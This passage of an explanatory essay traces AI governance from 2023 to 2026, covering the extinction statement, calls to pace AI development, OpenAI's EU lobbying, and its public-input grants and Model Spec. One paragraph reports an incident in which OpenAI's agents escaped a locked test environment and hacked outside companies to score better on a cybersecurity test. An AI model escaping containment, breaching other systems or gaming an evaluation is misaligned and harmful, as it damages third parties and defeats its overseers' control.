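On May 30, eight days after the post, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Sutskever signed it, as The Independent's *Mitigating ‘extinction’ from AI should be ‘global priority’, experts say* reported. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern neural networks.

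Few people at the leading companies had signed the March letter calling for a pause. The new statement proposed no action. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said he wanted to unite people who shared the concern but disagreed about the details, and that a list of 30 possible measures would have diluted the message.

Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, wrote that the letter's lack of detail probably attracted people like Altman, since it made the technology sound powerful without limiting what the companies could do. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harms companies were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* listed harms that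 concerned critics, including biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and damage to the climate.

Before the statement appeared, the technology columnist Brian Merchant had argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing strategy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The article also quoted the writer Alex Kantrowitz, who speculated that the campaign was linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then gained a say when legislators wrote them.

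The organizers had anticipated the complaint about present harms, writing in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it was crucial to address the damage AI was already doing. Hendrycks added that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to build institutions for the risks of more advanced AI.

The charge that the statement was marketing fits some signatories better than others. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely, and many of the academics had no product to sell. The charge is more plausible for Altman, who could sign without giving anything up, although he had endorsed specific restrictions on future systems the week before. A company can also profit from a true warning, so the motive does not settle how large the risk is.

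In October 2025 a much larger group rejected OpenAI's view that stopping would be too difficult. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. The center described the call as building on the 2023 statement.

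### What became of the proposals

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, gave the IAEA idea its most prominent early support on June 12, 2023, when he said in *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders* that he would be "favourable" to an AI agency on that model. He liked that the IAEA had expertise and some regulatory functions, "even if limited", but said that only member states could create such a body for AI. He also took the extinction warnings seriously, but insisted that they must not distract from harm already happening.

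Guterres launched an advisory body on AI that October, in remarks published as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*. Its final report in September 2024 stopped short of recommending an international agency.

Altman returned to the idea at a summit in New Delhi on February 19, 2026, saying that the world might need "something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally (Independent on Saturday, 2026). He now wanted such a body to respond rapidly to changing circumstances, which is hard for an organization whose members are governments.

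The idea of limiting the speed of progress returned that summer, after an accident at OpenAI. On July 21 the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He had told the Senate in 2023 to expect that OpenAI would one day have to stop.

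A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who by then ran his own company. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. According to the letter, every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, which is the problem the 2023 proposal for coordination was meant to solve. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI agreed that the world might at some point need to pace AI and offered to help build the tools.

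On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an immediate slowdown. Altman replied that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access Amodei had offered at Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Two days later, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman thought the shift toward safety would have a cost but be worth it. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to concentrate power in his own company, much as critics had questioned the motives behind the extinction statement.

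OpenAI was giving up more in 2026 than Altman had by signing in 2023. It had interrupted training in July and said in August that it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. But outside evaluators can only report on a company's progress, and a yearly limit would also need an agreed rate and someone to enforce it. Competitors who agree to hold back may also break competition law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Amodei wanted the US government to waive those rules and noted that there was nobody in Europe to ask for a similar waiver.

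The main intergovernmental proposal in early December 2026 came from Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

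Britain's AI Security Institute was to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and was offering to evaluate companies' models. The announcement did not limit the growth of capabilities or create an inspectorate with the power to restrict deployment. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that even this effort would need the support of the United States and China.

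## What came of the world tour and the grants for public input?

Altman began a world tour in the week of the Senate hearing. According to OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (June 29, 2023), he and his team spent four weeks visiting 25 cities in 22 countries on six continents. They met users, developers, policymakers and the public to hear what each community wanted from AI. On June 13, Altman told an audience of at least 1,000 at Singapore Management University that he also wanted to escape the Silicon Valley bubble (SMU, *Society has to co-evolve, so AI can't be developed in secret*).

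News reports broadly match OpenAI's figures. In late May, Curto News' *Creator of ChatGPT travels the world to defend AI* counted 16 cities on five continents, plus an appearance in Lisbon at the Bilderberg meeting, a private gathering of political and business leaders. By June 10, Altman had visited India and South Korea but had yet to visit Japan, Singapore, Indonesia and Australia, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Asia tour* (2023).

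OpenAI wrote that the team had met "dozens of senior policymakers and heads of state" but named none. Altman met Pedro Sánchez of Spain, Emmanuel Macron of France and Rishi Sunak of Britain in the week of May 22, and Narendra Modi of India and Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea in early June. Sunak met Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

The crowds were mostly friendly. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* (2023) described admirers mobbing Altman for selfies and business advice after one talk, while a protester outside used a megaphone to accuse him of having a Messiah complex. In India he told *The Economic Times* that he lost the most sleep over the idea that OpenAI had "already" done something really bad by launching ChatGPT.

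According to OpenAI, world leaders held "remarkably consistent" views. They wanted safety commitments from the leading laboratories and were open to a global framework for powerful future systems. These views were close to what OpenAI had proposed in its May 22 post on superintelligence. Without names or minutes, outsiders can't check how many leaders agreed. OpenAI's account also left out the tour's one open dispute, with the European Union.

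### The threat to leave Europe

The EU AI Act, still a draft in spring 2023, sorted AI systems mainly by use. Systems for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and education, would have to meet strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. A model like GPT-4 has no single use, so lawmakers had to decide whether these requirements applied to its developer, to a company that built a product with it, or both.

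In March, Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023) described proposals under which a company that substantially modified and distributed a general-purpose system would count as the provider of a high-risk system. The proposals would presumably have covered Microsoft. On May 11, two committees of the European Parliament approved a draft with separate duties for "foundation models", powerful models that are trained on large amounts of data and can be adapted to many uses.

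The dispute lasted three days. On Wednesday, May 24, Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act, and that OpenAI could decide to "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). He said that OpenAI would try to comply first, but that there were technical limits.

Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, wrote on Thursday that there was no point in attempting blackmail. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading the Act through the Parliament, said he did not expect lawmakers to weaken it and offered to invite Altman to explain his concerns.

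On Friday Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave. He was in Paris that day for a public interview at Station F, a startup campus. An audience member, adnanelhb, wrote down his answers in *A conversation with OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman*.

Altman had literally said only that a company must leave a market if it cannot obey the law there. But he said it while the law was still being negotiated, so Breton understandably took it as a threat. The remark had no visible benefit for OpenAI, and on June 14 the full Parliament approved its text with the duties for foundation models still in it. OpenAI had achieved more through quieter lobbying the year before.

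### What OpenAI had asked for in Brussels

On June 20, *TIME* published documents that Perrigo had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They begin in June 2022, when three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels and expressed concern that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. An official who knew about the meeting told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

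OpenAI followed up in September 2022 with a seven-page white paper. The company argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", although someone could use it in a high-risk way. It described its safeguards at length, including a ban on images of specific individuals and work on tools to detect AI-generated pictures. It also asked to be allowed to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment. The table compares OpenAI's main requests with the texts that followed.

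| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Separate and fewer duties for foundation models | Separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful |
| Drop an amendment making a system high-risk if its text or images could pass as human-made | No such amendment | No such rule; developers must mark AI-generated content |
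| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | An exemption for systems that do not materially affect human decisions | An exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people |

"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. The documents support her account of the result, but they do not show how much OpenAI contributed to it, because Microsoft and Google, which had far larger lobbying operations, were making the same argument about general-purpose systems.

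The EU still regulated OpenAI. Under the Parliament's text, the company would have had to assess risks, prevent its models from generating illegal content and disclose its use of copyrighted training material. The final Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of models above the Act's compute threshold, which GPT-4 probably exceeded, must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. OpenAI stayed in Europe, and in 2025 it signed the code of practice that sets out these duties in detail.

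OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for the white paper, that it had commented on the draft Act as it stood then, and that the Act had since "evolved substantially". A spokesperson said the company had supported the late addition of foundation models as a separate category.

OpenAI did not contradict itself on licensing. It wrote the white paper, which concerned GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before the Senate hearing. Altman told the senators that even the models of May 2023 did not need a license. A company can hold both views if it thinks the serious danger lies in future models.

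That explanation covers less of the white paper than it seems to. OpenAI was resisting duties much milder than a revocable license, and some of its requests, such as the one about job descriptions, had nothing to do with how capable a model is. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He pointed out that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but objected when lawmakers proposed making such measures a legal minimum. This criticism seems fairer to me.

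OpenAI could reply that lawmakers had designed the high-risk rules for single-purpose products, and that the rules fitted its models badly. The Parliament's decision to create a separate category suggests that lawmakers partly agreed.

OpenAI kept talking to EU officials after ChatGPT came out. On March 31, 2023, the day after the Italian regulator's order, it demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to the European Commission. An employee told the officials there that "learning by operating", OpenAI's term for releasing a model and adjusting it as people use it, was very important.

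### Ten experiments in public input

On May 25, the day after Altman's remark in London, OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public decide how AI systems should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and "ultimately decide on an outcome" in a transparent way. Each team had to build a prototype, test it with at least 500 people, publish a report by October 20 and release its code.

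The suggested questions were all about model behavior, such as when an assistant should give medical advice or emotional support, how it should discuss public figures, and whom an image generator should draw when a user asks for "a CEO". OpenAI chose this subject partly because it could test the answers by changing a model and comparing the versions. The grants did not cover economic questions, such as who should share in the benefits of AI. The results would not bind OpenAI, "at least for now", and the company cared more about new methods than about the answers. It described the program as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute.

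Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One of the ten winning projects, Generative Social Choice, was meant to sum up a population's opinions in a short list of statements without letting the majority fill the whole list.

Suppose 100 people have given their views and the list has room for five statements. Each statement then has to represent 20 people, so any 20 people who can agree on something have a fair claim to one place. The team's standard, justified representation, rules out any list that leaves 20 people accepting none of its statements if all 20 would accept the same alternative.

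A simple way to meet the standard is to choose the statements in rounds. Each round adds the statement that the most remaining people would accept, then sets aside everyone who accepts it. If 20 people who would all accept some statement S were still left after five rounds, S would have had at least 20 supporters in every round, and each chosen statement would have had at least as many. The five rounds would then have set aside at least 100 people, which is everyone, so no such group can be left.

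People can vote on each statement in a fixed set, but the team wanted its guarantee to cover every statement that anyone could write. It therefore used a language model both to predict whether a person would accept a statement and to draft statements that a given group could agree on. At a demonstration day recorded in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), the researchers acknowledged that the guarantee holds only if the model does both correctly. They had also found that the wording of a yes-or-no question affects who counts as a supporter, and were moving to several levels of approval.

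Another team, Collective Dialogues, looked for policies with support across political divides. Its method, called bridging, checks support within each group. A proposal liked by 95% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans has the same average support as one liked by 70% of each party, but only the second bridges the divide. At the demonstration day the team reported at least 70% support in every group it had measured, but wondered whether it had picked an easy subject. It then tried harder subjects, including vaccine information. By January 2024 every guideline it had produced with American participants had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

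This is an encouraging result, but people often agree on general guidelines and then disagree about cases. One of the most popular clauses, with 85% support on average, was only that the policy should be updated regularly. There was always a small group who objected to any limits on which questions an assistant could answer, and majority voting produced rules they strongly opposed.

Other results showed problems with using one survey to settle a model's rules. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that these optimists were more enthusiastic about how the models behaved. Most teams had serious trouble reaching people with poor internet access. Rappler, a news organization in the Philippines, found that speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper transcribed discussions in Tagalog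 and other Filipino languages poorly.

### Did the public change any rules?

Along with the January results, OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. The team had two members when VentureBeat interviewed them for *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* One of them, the researcher Tyna Eloundou, accepted that many people would call the goal a "moonshot".

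The other, product manager Teddy Lee, explained the reasons for the work in a talk that April (*Collective Alignment*, OpenAI, 2024). He said that no small group could be trusted to always choose well for everyone else, and that models suited to local cultures would sell better. He also hoped that models closer to what people wanted would give legislators less reason to act severely. That last reason somewhat supports the suspicion that the program was partly public relations, although a company can sincerely want both public input and lighter laws.

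Members of two of the grant teams developed their ideas further on their own. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) had the public set goals for a model and experts turn them into rules. In a trial on mental health, about 96% of the public participants agreed with the goals.

OpenAI's work on public input came to focus on the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, gave the first detailed account. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about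 80% of the time.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks. The participants all had to be able to read English, they never read the Model Spec, and OpenAI chose the prompts in advance. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may partly explain why its rankings matched the participants'.

The disagreements were concentrated in three areas: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned them into proposed changes, which it reviewed internally. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, one approved change concerned political persuasion. The old text already allowed general persuasive content that did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text added that this applies whatever the topic,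 politician or party. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), published that October, contains the same wording. A user can therefore ask for a speech explaining why a named candidate is the best choice.

Public input changed a rule, but only to clarify something it already allowed. OpenAI turned down or postponed the larger requests. Many participants wanted more freedom to tailor political messages to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass manipulation, one of the dangers Altman had discussed with the Senate. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it agreed in principle but needed better safeguards, and the October text still restricted erotica.

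There was a good argument for refusing on political targeting, since someone judging a single letter to a single voter has no reason to consider the effect of a campaign sending ten million of them. But the survey was not a democratic process under OpenAI's own definition from 2023, because the participants did not exchange opinions, deliberate or decide anything. OpenAI did not ask them whether the new wording matched what they had meant, and it acknowledged that such an automated process might not give its rules enough legitimacy.

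The team's next project tried to record why people preferred one answer to another. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for answers to 986 prompts, drawn from the same participants. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion called for no moral or religious commentary and another called for Islamic context. Participants rated criteria from −10 to 10, and the full version of the dataset gives each one a weight of

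average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

With equal ratings, a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one that only its author rated, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. When the researchers tested these weights on pairs of new answers, the weights predicted which answer a person would prefer a little over 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time, so they describe a group's average taste better than they predict what any one member wants.

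The dataset is for measuring models and did not itself change the Model Spec. Its first author, Zoë Hitzig, resigned the following month over OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) still listed collective alignment among the ways the company gathers public feedback. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. People outside the company can advise but not vote.
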